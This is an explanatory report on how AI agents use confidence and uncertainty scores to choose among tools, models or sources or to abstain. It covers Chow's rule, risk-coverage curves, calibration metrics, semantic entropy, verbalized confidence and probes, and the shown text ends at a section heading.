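# Choosing among several tools or models by estimated uncertainty

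## Answering, abstaining and choosing: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can act on its own, for example by searching the web, running code or calling another model. It often collects more than one candidate answer to the same question and must then use one or decline to answer. A common method is to give each candidate a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the answer is correct. An uncertainty score is meant to fall as that chance rises. The agent uses the candidate with the highest confidence score and abstains when even that score is too low. In this report, a source is anything that can supply an answer or evidence, such as a model, a tool, a retrieved document or the agent's own memory. Most of the theory is decades older than language models.

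Suppose a user asks such an agent the price of an adult ticket to a certain museum. From what its model learned in training, the agent produces an answer of 18 euros. A web search finds a page that lists 22, and a larger model, which the agent can call for a fee, gives 20. The first answer has a score of 0.92, computed from the probability that the agent's model assigned to the words of the answer. The web page has a score of 0.71, which is the search tool's measure of how well the page matches the question. The larger model gave "80%" when prompted for its confidence. At most one of the three prices is right, so the probabilities that they are correct can add up to no more than 1. The scores add up to 2.43, so they cannot all be such probabilities, and it would be risky to choose 18 euros just because it has the highest score.

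It helps to start with an agent that has only one source.

### One source: answer or abstain

Selective prediction means answering only when a confidence score passes a threshold, and abstaining otherwise. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write such a system as a pair (f, g). The predictor f produces an answer to a question x. The selection function g takes a value between 0 and 1, the probability that the system gives out that answer instead of abstaining. In practice g is nearly always a plain yes or no: 1 if the confidence score is at or above a threshold, 0 if it is below. Two numbers describe how the pair performs:

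coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

X is a randomly drawn question, Y is its right answer, and E is the average over all questions. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those questions. If a system faces 200 questions, answers 150 and gets 12 of those wrong, its coverage is 75% and its selective risk is 12/150, or 8%.

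Because the formula divides by coverage, selective risk is measured only over the questions the system answers. A system that answers one question in a thousand, and gets it right, has a selective risk of zero, so neither selective risk nor coverage is very informative without the other.

Papers differ on whether a higher score favors accepting or rejecting an answer. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, accept an answer when the score g is at or above the threshold. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, uses g for an uncertainty score and accepts an answer when g is at or below the threshold.

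### Chow's rule

Where the threshold belongs depends on what errors and abstentions cost. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention d. If the answer at hand has a chance p of being right, then answering costs 1 − p on average, and abstaining costs d for certain. Answering is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ d, which is to say when

p ≥ 1 − d.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. The agent should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 80% when d = 0.2, or at least 95% when d = 0.05. On a question with four options, the most likely option always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so an agent with d above 0.75 should never abstain.

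The same steps work for costs other than 0 and 1. Chow (1957) put separate weights on errors, rejections and correct recognitions. If a wrong answer costs w, an abstention d and a right answer r, the agent should answer when p ≥ (w − d)/(w − r). If an error costs ten times as much as an abstention and a right answer costs nothing, the threshold is 0.9. Under the simple costs above, the threshold is 1 − d whatever the class priors (how common each answer is overall), because the priors already enter through p. Rabanser instead describes the threshold as depending on the priors as well as on the cost of abstaining.

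Often nobody can set d, because it requires saying how many wrong ticket prices are worth one "I don't know". *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares the cost-based formulation with two that don't need d. One fixes a maximum selective risk and seeks the largest coverage within it. The other fixes a minimum coverage and seeks the lowest selective risk. The paper proves that the same kind of strategy is optimal for all three, with only the position of a threshold changing. The strategy computes the expected loss of each answer, accepts answers below the threshold and rejects those above it. If the target requires it, the strategy also accepts a random fraction of the answers exactly at the threshold.

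All this assumes that p is the true probability of being right, but an agent has only an estimate. Suppose d = 0.2 and the agent estimates p as 0.85 for every answer in a batch, but only 60% are right. Because 0.85 is above the threshold of 0.80, the agent answers, with an average loss of 0.4 per question instead of the 0.2 it would have lost by abstaining. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports gains on satellite-type image data.

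### A risk-coverage curve from ten answers

A small invented example shows the trade-off between coverage and selective risk. An agent has answered ten questions, six of them correctly, and the table lists its answers from the highest score to the lowest. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk if the agent accepts that answer and all those above it.

| Score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
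|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.94 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.91 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.86 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.82 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.74 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.65 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.58 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.28 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Plotted with coverage along the bottom and selective risk up the side, these points make a risk-coverage curve. It runs along zero as far as 30%, jumps to 25% at the first confident mistake, sinks to 17% as two right answers come in, and then climbs unevenly to 40%, the error rate of an agent that never abstains. With thousands of questions the teeth mostly disappear and the curve tends to rise smoothly. (El-Yaniv and Wiener drew theirs with risk along the bottom, so older plots may look turned on their side.)

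Each threshold corresponds to a point on this curve, and the losses assigned to errors and abstentions determine which point to choose. With a loss of 1 per error and d = 0.3 per abstention, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.7. The agent then answers six questions, gets one of them wrong and abstains on four, for a total loss of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Answering every question would give a loss of 4, and abstaining on every question a loss of 3. A threshold of 0.9 would have given a slightly lower loss, 2.1, but ten questions are too few to justify changing the threshold.

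The best possible curve comes from a perfect ranking, which would put all six right answers first. Its selective risk stays at zero up to 60% coverage. After that only wrong answers are left to add, so the risk rises to 1/7 at 70%, 2/8 at 80%, and so on to 40% at full coverage. Rabanser and Papernot state this bound in terms of accuracy. If the predictor is right on a share a of all questions, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is 1 while c ≤ a, and a/c beyond that. They call the distance between the bound and the actual curve the selective classification gap. In the table, the gap is 17 percentage points at 60% coverage and zero at 80%, where the agent has made two errors, the same number as a perfect ranking would.

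The gap measures the quality of a confidence score more fairly than the height of the curve does. A predictor that makes fewer mistakes has a lower curve even if its confidence scores are poor, because there are fewer mistakes to filter out.

Abstaining can greatly reduce the error rate on real data. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained a network to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 test set into ten categories. They used one of the simplest scores available, the largest class probability in the network's output. The error rate was 6.79% at full coverage, 2.89% at 90%, 1.05% at 80% and 0.42% at 70%. Abstaining on three images in ten therefore cut the error rate on the rest to about one-sixteenth of its full-coverage value. However, these are clean images from the same collection as the training data, and there is no reason to expect as steep a drop for an agent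 that answers open questions from the web.

In the same experiments, Geifman and El-Yaniv chose a threshold on the training images to give 75% coverage, but coverage on the test images was 64%. Choosing the threshold on fresh examples fixes most of this gap, and the examples do not need labels if the threshold is only meant to set coverage.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways, calibration and discrimination, and it can easily have one without the other. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are right. If a score is well calibrated, 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

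If a model is right on 60% of questions and every answer gets a score of 0.6, the scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for selection. Any threshold accepts all the answers or none of them, so an agent that wants to answer only half the questions has to pick that half at random. Its selective risk is 40% at every coverage.

The same model might instead give its answers a score of 0.99 when they are right and 0.98 when they are wrong. These scores are badly wrong as probabilities, since answers with a score of 0.98 are never right, but a threshold of 0.985 perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones. An agent that treated the scores as probabilities and applied Chow's rule with d = 0.2 would answer everything and get 40% wrong.

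Three measures come up again and again in this field, and they respond differently to these cases.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. Sort the n answers into bins by score. In each bin take the average score and the share of right answers, and note the difference between them, ignoring its sign. The ECE is the average of these differences, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

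ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy in bin b − average score in bin b|

The best possible ECE is zero. The result depends on the bins, sometimes heavily. For the ten answers in the table, two bins of five answers each give an ECE of 0.12, while ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) give 0.29. With few answers per bin, chance alone produces large differences, so an ECE is hard to interpret without the bins and sample size.

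The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (score − outcome)²

Lower is better. It needs no bins, and it reacts to calibration and discrimination together.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The table has six right and four wrong answers, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

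| Score | ECE (ten equal-width bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten answers above | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1 |

The constant 0.6 does better on both ECE and the Brier score than the confidence score that ranks answers perfectly. But the perfect ranking is more useful to an agent that only has to decide when to abstain. A developer who picks confidence scores by ECE could end up with the constant, which gives the agent no basis for choosing which questions to answer.

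Poor calibration is also easier to repair than poor ranking. Recalibration, which means fitting a map from raw scores to observed accuracy on labelled examples, would turn 0.99 into 1 and 0.98 into 0, so the scores would match accuracy exactly. If every score is 0.6, no map can separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives them all the same new score. Any map that always rises with the raw score also keeps the answers in the same order, so at any given coverage the agent accepts the same answers and makes the same errors. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on three kinds of image classifier. A standard recalibration method improved ECE on all three but left the selective classification gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the answers, reduced the gap most. Their main experiments cover synthetic and image data, with only a preliminary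 look at language models, but the argument about order is mathematical and holds for any score.

### Several sources

Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score proper if it puts questions in the same order as their true expected loss. They show that, with one source, a proper score is enough to build the best possible selection function for deciding when to abstain. The score need not be a probability, or even lie between 0 and 1. The agent's developers can find a suitable threshold by trying several on labelled questions.

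Suppose the agent already has every source's answer, so consulting them adds no further loss, and let p_k be the chance that source k is right on this question. The expected loss from using source k is 1 − p_k, and the loss from abstaining is still d. The agent minimizes expected loss by taking the source with the largest p_k and using its answer if that p_k is at least 1 − d, and abstaining otherwise. Choosing among sources therefore requires more than a ranking within each source, because the agent must compare probabilities from different sources.

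In the museum ticket example, suppose that over many past questions, every right answer from memory scored above 0.95 and every wrong one below, while for web pages the dividing line was 0.60. Both scores have an AUROC of 1, yet an agent that picks the highest score would choose the memory answer, which is wrong at 0.92, over the web answer, which is right at 0.71. Separate thresholds for the two sources would prevent this error. They would not help when two conflicting answers both clear their thresholds, because a threshold only sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable.

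The agent needs a common scale for comparing its sources, and the natural one is the chance of being right. Suppose its developers have kept a log of past questions on which the three sources disagreed and had roughly these scores. Memory was right in 15% of those cases, the web page in 70%, the larger model in 10%, and none of them in the remaining 5%. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.4, the agent should answer 22 euros, for an average penalty of 0.3. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.2, it should say that it does not know, since 70% falls short of the required 80%. Going by the raw scores, it would have answered 18 euros, for an average penalty of 0.85, which is much higher than the penalty for abstaining in either case.

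The log covers only cases of disagreement. Across all questions, the larger model may well be right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. But the questions on which two other sources contradict it are harder and more unusual, so its overall calibration does not carry over to them.

Some common scales are unsuitable for comparing an agent's sources. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) converts each forecasting error into its percentile rank within its own series, so that one model can learn from series of very different sizes when to withhold a forecast. This suits the paper's purpose, but it would mislead an agent choosing among sources, because the best tenth of a bad source's answers would rank the same as the best tenth of a good source's.

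Calibration alone is also not enough. If memory always scores 0.70 and web search always scores 0.75, and both scores are accurate, the agent will use web search every time. That is the best choice these scores allow, but the agent could have made it in advance without scoring anything. To gain from choosing question by question, the agent needs scores that are comparable across sources and also vary with the question.

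### Where the ideas come from

Chow's 1957 paper treated character recognition as a problem of statistical inference, assumed that the character styles and noise statistics were known, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow's 1970 paper worked out the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate of an optimal system. For the next forty years, researchers mostly added a reject option to one learning method after another. In an early example for neural networks, *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson compared two designs that are still in use, a threshold on the network's strongest output and a second network trained to accept or reject the first one's decisions.

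El-Yaniv and Wiener gave the field its current vocabulary in 2010 and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner could achieve. They worked in a noise-free setting, where some rule in the learner's repertoire is exactly right. The learner can then guarantee zero errors by answering only when all the rules that fit its training data agree. This strategy is optimal and uses no confidence threshold. With a finite repertoire, the share of questions the learner must refuse shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With an infinite repertoire, it may have to refuse every question, as in a case they construct for linear classifiers.

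In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* added a rejection rule to an already trained network to meet a user's chosen risk level with high probability. Their SelectiveNet of 2019 trains the predictor and the selection function together for a target coverage. On CIFAR-10, the simple score had already reduced the selective risk from 6.79% to 1.05% at 80% coverage. SelectiveNet reduced it to 0.86% at the same coverage, a real but much smaller gain.

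Choosing among sources comes from a separate line of research, which computer scientists call algorithm selection. John Rice formulated the problem in 1976 as assigning an algorithm from a given set to each problem instance so that overall performance, by a chosen measure, is as good as possible. The best-known application is to solvers for logical satisfiability problems, where one solver may finish in seconds on an instance that another fails to solve. SATzilla, an early and successful system, predicted how each solver would perform on an instance and ran the one it expected to do best.

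Two conditions from that work apply directly to agents. The candidates have to complement each other, since a source that is right whenever any other source is right should get every question. Working out which candidate to use must also take fewer resources than the choice saves. In algorithm selection, the predictions for different solvers were already comparable because they were all running times in seconds. An agent's scores come from word probabilities, search engines and a model's statements about itself, so they have to be put on a common scale before they can be compared.

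## Where an agent's uncertainty scores come from

In the museum example, the agent's own answer, 18 euros, got a score of 0.92 from the probabilities of its words. A developer could also have scored the answer by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often that answer came back, by asking the model how confident it was, or by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer because they measure different things, and none of them checks whether the price is correct.

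### Token probability

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens already written. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) distinguishes uncertainty about a single token from uncertainty about the whole sequence. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

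Each further token multiplies that product by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to get low probabilities merely for being long. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

score = exp( (1/N) · Σ log P(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1}) )

Here x is the prompt, y_i is the i-th token of the answer and N is the number of tokens. Suppose the model gave "18" a probability of 0.85 and "euros", which was almost certain to follow, a probability of 0.996. The product is 0.85 and the geometric mean is 0.92, the score in the museum example. If the model had written "An adult ticket costs 18 euros", with 0.996 for every word except the number, the score would have been 0.97. The extra words would have raised the score even though the number was just as doubtful.

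Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, had a small model write a short answer, a longer explanation and some formatting. The token score had an AUROC of 0.80 when they averaged it over the short answer alone, and 0.64 when they averaged it over the whole output.

Token entropy is a related score that uses the whole distribution at each position. It is computed as −Σ p(v) log p(v) over all tokens v and usually averaged over the answer. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Both scores take almost no extra computation once the answer is generated, if the developer can see the probabilities.

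Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that this mixes doubt about the meaning with doubt about the phrasing. For example, "18 euros" and "€18" split the probability although they are the same answer. A fluent falsehood can also be very predictable. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) therefore uses the length-normalized log-probability only as an input to a separate estimate of an agent's chance of success. Earlier, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested the early language models T5, BART and GPT-2 and found their probabilities poorly calibrated on question answering.

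A confidence score may behave differently when a model reasons before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) used Qwen3, which can run with or without written reasoning, so the same model could be tested both ways. In a formula that combined six confidence signals, the probability of the answer tokens had a positive weight with reasoning off and a negative one with reasoning on. Althoubi suggests that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so the final probability mostly reflects how firmly it was settled. The reversal appeared in the 8-billion-parameter version but not the 32-billion one, and a negative weight alongside five other signals does not prove that the score would mislead if used alone.

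### Agreement among repeated samples

Repeated sampling needs only the model's text. The agent asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the most common answer. This method is called self-consistency, and the share of samples that give that answer serves as a confidence score. Suppose five samples for the museum question are "18 euros" three times, "€18" once and "16 euros" once. Four of the five give the same price, so the score is 0.80.

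A program that compared the strings letter by letter would have counted only three. Prices are easy to convert to a standard form, but sentences are not, and semantic entropy is a way around this. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if each one entails the other; a separate model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, makes that decision. If P(C_k) is the share of group k, then

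semantic entropy = −Σ P(C_k) · log P(C_k)

The museum answers form two groups with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.50 (with natural logarithms). Without the grouping, "€18" would count as a third answer and the entropy would be 0.95. The entropy would be 0 if all five answers matched and 1.61 if they gave five different prices.

These figures count every sample equally, but some versions weight samples by probability. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses the sequence probabilities, scaled to add up to 1 over the samples. If the model assigned 0.85 to "18 euros", 0.06 to "€18" and 0.05 to "16 euros", the group for 18 would have 98% of the weight and the entropy would fall to 0.09. This weighting counts the model's preference twice, because likely answers already appear more often among the samples. A threshold chosen for one version would not work for the other.

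The grouping can also go wrong. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives examples in which the two-way entailment test separates answers that differ only in phrasing or in an extra correct detail, which makes the model look less certain than it is. The paper proposes comparing embeddings instead, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This takes less compute and tolerates small differences better, but it may also group "18 euros" with "16 euros".

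A deeper weakness is that agreement measures only the model's consistency. If the museum raised its price from 18 to 22 euros after the model was trained, all five samples may give the old price. Agreement is then perfect and semantic entropy is zero, but the answer is wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeats each time it is sampled, which they call self-consistent errors. They drew 15 samples per question and counted a wrong default answer as self-consistent if every sample meant the same thing as it did. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on school-level science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 at separating right answers from errors that varied between samples. For self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. A score no better than chance is nearly inevitable here, because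 an error repeated in every sample has the lowest possible entropy and a right answer can at best tie with it. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. For the smaller Qwen3 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, this chance was 38% with reasoning off and 51% with it on. It rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two model sizes. Agreement between samples was still a good score, and its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 with reasoning on and 0.95 with it off.

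Results on harder questions are less encouraging. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found only a weak correlation between agreement and correctness. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of those where at least 80% of its samples agreed. The 48% is a rough figure because, as Althoubi notes, the runs came from students on a course who did not log the exact model version. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now.

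Asking a different model may expose errors that asking the same model again cannot. Tan and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But in an exploratory check, Ding found that confident errors often recurred across models from different providers, so a second model's agreement is useful evidence but not independent confirmation.

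### Asking the model for its confidence

Verbalized confidence is a probability that the model writes in words or digits when prompted for one. The prompt might ask for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. This adds a few tokens to the output and works with any model that produces text. If the agent's model answers the museum question with "18 euros, 95%", the same answer has a score of 0.92 from token probabilities, 0.80 from agreement and 0.95 from verbalized confidence. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent would answer if it used token probabilities or verbalized confidence, and abstain if it used agreement.

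P(True) is a related method in which the model judges a proposed answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True". The method needs one extra short call and, unlike verbalized confidence, access to token probabilities. Because the model chooses between two fixed options, the wording of the original answer no longer lowers the score directly, though it can still influence the model's choice.

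Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) by pairing the right option of a multiple-choice question with a randomly chosen wrong one, and found the scores well calibrated. A random wrong option is probably easier to reject than a mistake the model would make itself. Models fine-tuned on human feedback, as chat models usually are, looked very poorly calibrated. The researchers corrected most of this by setting the temperature to 2.5, which means dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. With two options, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. Because this is a form of recalibration, it doesn't change discrimination.

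When a model writes down its confidence in an answer, that number is also generated text, and it can depend on things other than whether the answer is correct. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) inserted an answer of their choice into the model's output and had the model generate only the probability. On average, the model gave the right answer 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. On TriviaQA, confidence in two accepted spellings of the same right answer differed by 0.114 on average, about twice the average gap between right and wrong answers across all the datasets.

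### How the prompt changes the score

Token scores depend on the prompt too, because every token probability is conditional on the text before it. Kim and Kang tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer, its verbalized confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when computing its token score.

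The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question. For the same answers, it was 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a guess and a probability. The original prompt also raised the token scores' AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, with an increase in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Verbalized scores, whose AUROC was 0.702 in both cases, therefore discriminated better than token scores after the bare question but worse after the original prompt. This may help explain why earlier comparisons of the two methods disagreed.

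Most of the change came from the instruction. A prompt that asked only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, removed most of the difference. This is probably because a chat model given only a question tends to begin with a full sentence, so it assigns a low probability to answering with just "18 euros", even if it would name that price.

Kim and Kang recommend computing the score and setting any threshold under the prompt the agent uses, because a recalibration map fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another. They also found that, under the original prompt, answers the model had generated with that prompt scored 0.187 higher than answers it had generated to the same questions with a different prompt. If an agent uses token probability to check a price from a web page, that price will therefore probably score lower than one the agent generated itself, regardless of which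 is correct.

### Probes on internal states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes at each layer and token, and estimates the chance that the answer is right. Developers train it on answers already marked as right or wrong. Running the probe adds very little computation. Kossen and colleagues instead train probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, so the agent doesn't have to sample repeatedly while it runs. Such a probe would presumably share semantic entropy's weakness on self-consistent errors.

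Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, developed a method for tool calls, in which the model writes a command such as a request for the weather in Sydney over five days. MICE stands for model-internal confidence estimators, and it works as follows:

1. The model writes the tool call in the usual way.
2. At each earlier layer, the method converts the hidden states into tokens as if that layer were the last. This gives one preliminary version of the call per layer, mostly gibberish in the early layers and closer to the final text in the later ones.
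3. A separate language model measures how similar each preliminary version is to the final call.
4. A classifier takes these similarities, together with the product of the call's token probabilities, and estimates the chance that the call is correct.

The idea is that a call that takes shape gradually over the later layers may deserve more trust than one that changes abruptly at the end. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so its classifier takes 31 similarities and one token probability as inputs. Subramani and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,500 labelled calls to 50 tools.

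An agent then used the score to decide whether to execute each call, earning 1 point for a correct call and nothing for abstaining. When a wrong call lost 9 points, which sets the threshold for executing at 0.9, the agent lost an average of 0.323 points per call using the raw token probability. With recalibrated probabilities it averaged zero, the same as never calling a tool, and with the best version of MICE it gained 0.024. When a wrong call lost only 1 point, the agent averaged 0.015 points with the raw probability, 0.033 with the better of two recalibrated versions and 0.100 with MICE.

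Recalibration therefore prevented the heavy losses, and the internal features added a modest gain. But when the researchers left one tool at a time out of the training data, MICE did no better on that tool than the recalibrated token probability. The raw token probability was also the most important single input to the classifier. The experiments cover one synthetic dataset and three models of at most 8 billion parameters.

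Probes also perform better than other scores on self-consistent errors. The table gives AUROC values from Tan and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

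For the last row, a second model read the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's hidden states contributed to the score. In a test with a different answering model, even 3-billion-parameter models helped as the second model. These probes were trained on data from the same dataset as the test questions. A probe trained on trivia and tested on the science questions reached only 0.73 on self-consistent errors.

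### Calibration without discrimination

Alves and Vermeersch compared several of these scores for gated automation, in which a system acts on answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Their model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, answered 10,705 questions and got 81% right. For nearly all of the questions, the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The last two columns show the share of answers the system could act on while keeping those answers at least 90% or 95% accurate.

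| Score | AUROC | ECE | Share at 90% accuracy | Share at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% |
| Text-only classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Same model as judge, in a separate call | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% |

Verbalized confidence tied for the best ECE in the table but could not automate any answers. Its scores clustered near the model's overall accuracy, much like the constant score of 0.6 described earlier, and took only eight distinct values, which left few possible thresholds. The probe's ECE was three times as high, but it automated most of the workload. Standard recalibration then cut the probe's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006.

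A decomposition of the Brier score makes the difference explicit:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability error is the squared gap between score and accuracy, averaged over bins. Resolution measures how far the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on that overall accuracy. Verbalized confidence had a reliability error of 0.006 and a resolution of 0.012, compared with 0.07 and 0.064 for the probe. Their Brier scores were almost the same, at about 0.15 for verbalized confidence and 0.16 for the probe, so they didn't show which score was more useful, even though the Brier score depends on both reliability and resolution. Recalibration removed nearly all of the probe's reliability error and lowered its Brier score to 0.09.

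The exact ranking of the methods may not hold for other models. The judge and the verbalized scores came from a very small model, and larger models may do better at both. The comparison also left out repeated sampling. Egen AI, the consulting company that employs both researchers, paid for the work. On the 164 questions that came without a passage, the judge had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe, but the sample was too small to show which was better. On six other datasets, where the model was right 65% of the time, the probe could automate only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, even with a new threshold chosen for those data.

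A score can also earn a high AUROC over many questions by separating easy questions from hard ones, yet not help an agent choose among candidate answers to the same question. In the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe the ability to tell right from wrong answers to the same question as within-question discrimination, and report that scores with good overall calibration often lack it. Consistent with this, Althoubi found that weighting sampled answers by a confidence score never significantly improved on a plain majority vote in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. The two votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

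### Access and cost

The choice of score often depends on what a model's provider makes available. Many of the most capable models are closed, so an agent cannot use probes on their hidden states. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models do not consistently return token probabilities either. An agent needs those probabilities to compute token scores or the standard form of P(True). The text-only classifier in the table above avoids this problem because it uses only the question, the passage and the answer, but it needs thousands of labelled answers.

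Repeated sampling works with closed models, but its cost grows with the length of the agent's run. An agent that takes 40 steps and samples five outputs at each makes 200 model calls instead of 40. Running the samples in parallel saves time but not money. An agent could take repeated samples only before its final answer or an action it cannot undo, but it would then have no score for the other steps.

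Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, concludes that prompting the model for its confidence is the only practical option for agents built on commercial models. That may be too strong for short tasks, where sampling an answer five times is often feasible. But it holds for long runs, so many agents have to rely on verbalized confidence, the score that discriminated worst in the comparison by Alves and Vermeersch.

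## Comparing scores from different sources

An agent that holds several answers to one question should use the answer most likely to be right, given the question and all the scores. If x is the question and s_1, …, s_K are the scores from K sources, the agent should choose the source k with the largest value of

P(answer k is correct | x, s_1, …, s_K)

and abstain if even that value is below 1 − d, as Chow's rule requires. Sources that give the same answer share one probability.

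Agents rarely have these probabilities, so they usually take the answer with the highest raw score. This highest-score rule makes the right choice if a score of, for example, 0.8 means an 80% chance of being correct whichever source it comes from, and seeing the other scores doesn't change that chance. Neither condition held in the museum example.

### Scores on different scales

Suppose source A always states a confidence of 0.95 and is right 60% of the time, while source B always states 0.80 and is right 80% of the time. An agent that picks the source with the highest score always picks A, so it is right 60% of the time. Recalibration changes A's score to 0.60 and leaves B's at 0.80. The agent then picks B and is right 80% of the time.

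Like the constant scores for memory and web search earlier, this gives the agent only a fixed preference. The agent still cannot identify the questions that A gets right and B gets wrong.

Real models also differ in the scale of their uncertainty scores. Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, compared two families of small open models on reasoning problems. The total token entropy of the Llama models was mostly below 100, while that of the Qwen3 models ran from 100 to 1,000, yet Qwen3 was right more often. An agent that chose the answer with lower entropy would have favored the weaker family. Part of the entropy gap is probably due to length, since total entropy adds up over tokens and Qwen3 tends to write more as it checks and revises its work before answering.

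The scale can shift even when one model does all the scoring. In the 2026 paper *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, models rated each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. Only one option can be right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. Depending on the scoring method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, and between 135% and 243% when it presented each option as the user's. If an agent's model scores both its own museum price and the one from the web, the score for its own price is probably more inflated.

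### Calibrated sources can still mislead

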